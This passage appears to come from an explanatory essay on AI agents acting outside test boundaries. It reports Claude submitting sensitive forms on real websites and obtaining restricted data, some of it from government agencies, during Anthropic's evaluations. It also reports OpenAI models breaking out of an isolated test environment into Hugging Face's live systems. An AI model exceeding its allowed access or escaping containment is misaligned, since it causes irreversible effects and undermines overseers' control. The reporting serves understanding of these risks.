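Less serious cases also occurred outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites and obtaining data that sites had restricted. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but resetting the test can't withdraw a form that someone has already read.

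Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This makes a reset more likely to undo everything an agent has done, but only if the environment stays closed. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.
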